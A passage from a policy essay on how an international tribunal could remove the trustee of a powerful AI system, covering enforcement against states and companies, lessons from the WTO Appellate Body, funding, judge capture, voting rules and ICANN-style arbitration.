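The company version is probably the easiest to enforce. State A's officials could change the ownership of the operating company as they would after an ordinary court case, and the company has no army to resist them. But State A's government might still try to protect its national AI champion. The treaty could let it object to a particular successor on security grounds but require it to accept the next candidate on the list, so that it could not use security objections to keep the old trustee.

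In the state-body version, a removal order requires State A to hand one of its most valuable assets to someone else. State A's law making the tribunal's rulings binding might be enough if its government usually obeys its judges. If it doesn't, the tribunal would be asking the government to act against itself.

The founders of an international organization can put everything in one treaty, and no company or parliament has to change its existing charter. Even if State A refused to cooperate, other members could withhold their decryption keys from the old trustee and give them to the successor. But half the data centers might be in State A. If its soldiers surrounded them, the other members could shut the system down, but they could run it elsewhere only if they had enough chips.

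### Whether powerful states would join

The most obvious objection is that the countries with the best AI would not join. The United States has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, and neither it nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. If they were the only countries with trustees that might need to be removed, a tribunal without them would have very few cases to hear.

The United States and China have both accepted a compulsory international court when they got something valuable in return. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can bring cases against each other without asking for consent each time, and the two countries have each sued the other. The United States accepted this system in 1995, and China in 2001, because membership gave their exporters better access to foreign markets.

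An AI treaty would need a similar bargain. Its members could buy AI services only from trustees that accept the tribunal, and members that make chips or chip-making machines could supply only those trustees. Forethought suggests that countries such as the Netherlands and Japan could use similar threats to win a share of control over an American AI project. Carrying out the threats would hurt the countries that made them, because their hospitals might lose access to the best models. State A would have to believe that enough countries were willing to accept that harm.

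While a government does not know which country will lead in AI, it has good reason to want a court that can judge the winner, in case the winner is another country. Once it is clearly ahead, it has less to gain. American companies are ahead in 2026, so it may already be late to persuade Washington to accept such a court, though the best Chinese models are only months behind.

A less ambitious start would be a broad treaty with few duties and optional agreements that states can join later, as Huang proposes for a world AI organization. More states would probably sign it. But if the tribunal were optional, State A could join the organization without accepting the tribunal, and its trustee would be as safe from removal as it is now.

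The tribunal would be much easier to create for a trustee that does not exist yet. If 20 countries paid for a shared AI project, they could include the tribunal in their agreement before anyone had built a model or had a position to defend. The tribunal would have no power over an American company, but people could use it to hold the new trustee to its promises.

### How members can starve a court

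A state can also join a court and then stop it from working. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, had seven members, and each appeal needed three. Appointments required consensus, so a single country could block them. American officials complained that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations and missing its 90-day deadline. The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016 and then, from 2017, every new appointment. By mid-December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

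Since then, a country that loses at the first stage has been able to keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that has no members. In 2020, the European Union, China and others set up a substitute to hear appeals among themselves. It works for the countries that joined, which do not include the United States.

The rules of the law of the sea tribunal would have prevented this failure. Its judges keep working until they are replaced, and electing a new one takes a two-thirds vote, not consensus. Under those rules, the United States would have needed the help of many other WTO members to delay new appointments, and the old judges would have stayed in the meantime.

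A tribunal is also vulnerable to pressure from whoever funds it. Member states and the Seabed Authority pay for the law of the sea tribunal. Judges' pay cannot be cut during their terms, but governments can still pay late or refuse to fund enough staff. An AI tribunal could have an endowment, which the trustee would pay for as a condition of its license. A $500 million fund earning 4% a year would provide $20 million annually without spending the principal. Because the trustee would pay once, before any case, it could not threaten to withhold money over a judgment against it.

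None of this would protect the court if a state left altogether or punished the court's judges, as the United States has done to judges of the International Criminal Court. Some of the endowment could pay and protect judges under sanctions, if that money were held in banks outside State A's reach.

### Who would try to control the judges

Control of a tribunal that could decide who runs the world's most capable AI would be very valuable. The trustee would want friendly judges to keep it in place, and a rival state or company might want judges who would remove a good trustee so that a weaker one could take over.

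Requiring more votes for removal makes it harder for a rival to get rid of a good trustee but easier for a bad trustee to stay. Suppose all 21 judges vote. With a simple majority, 11 votes can remove the trustee, and 11 allies on the court can block its removal. With a two-thirds rule, removal takes 14 votes, so a rival has to win over three more judges, but a bad trustee needs only eight allies to block its removal.

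As with the standard of proof, the better voting rule depends on which mistake would be worse. A two-thirds rule makes sense for a final removal if the successor is much less experienced. A simple majority would be safer for a short suspension, because the judges can reverse it. The closed list of grounds would also help guard against a corrupt majority, which would have to explain in writing which listed duty the trustee had breached. The public could compare that explanation with the evidence.

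Some critics would say that someone could capture a tribunal too, and that it is safer to have several competing AI developers and no trustee. That may be right, but it is an argument against giving one body so much power. If such a body exists, letting it judge its own conduct is riskier than having a court that someone might corrupt.

### Arbitration without a treaty

A company can accept outside judges without waiting for governments to agree, by putting an arbitration clause in its charter or contracts.

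The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its articles of incorporation require it to act for the benefit of the internet community as a whole. If ICANN breaks its articles or bylaws, anyone materially harmed as a result, in any country, can bring a claim against it before a panel of independent arbitrators.

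The first such case ended in 2010. ICM Registry had applied to run ".xxx", a domain for pornography, and ICANN had turned it down. Two of the three panelists found that ICANN had not applied its documented policies neutrally and fairly. The ruling was advisory, but ICANN approved the domain the next year. Since 2016, ICANN's bylaws have made such rulings binding.

The arbitrators still cannot remove ICANN's leaders. Since 2016, a separate body representing several groups of internet users, businesses and governments has been able to recall nearly the whole board. ICANN accepted that power partly because the US government was giving up its supervision of the domain name system and wanted another check in its place. A government deciding whether to license an AI trustee would have similar leverage.

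An AI company could go further by tying arbitration to ownership. Suppose it gives a bank in Switzerland one special share that normally has no votes. If arbitrators in Geneva find one of the listed breaches, the share gains the power to replace the whole board, and the bank must use that power to appoint the people named in the charter. Nobody would have to seize a data center, because the new directors would have authority over the company and its staff.

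This could work for a company that wanted to bind itself, and the charter could let the teacher in Nairobi bring a claim. Other courts would enforce a money award under the New York Convention. But someone has to persuade the company to accept the clause, and the special share must carry a veto over its later deletion.

Arbitration is less useful against the other kinds of trustee. Governments often agree to arbitrate with foreign investors, but those tribunals normally order compensation and do not decide who runs a state agency. An international organization could accept arbitration in its contracts with hospitals, but that would give the hospitals a remedy for overcharging, not a way to remove the organization as trustee.

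State A also has final authority over a company on its territory. The US government, for example, can cite national security to block foreigners from taking control of American businesses. If the bank in Switzerland tried to appoint a new board, State A's officials might treat that as a foreign takeover. State A's parliament could also cancel the special share by law, and the arbitrators in Geneva would have no jurisdiction over State A because it never signed the charter.
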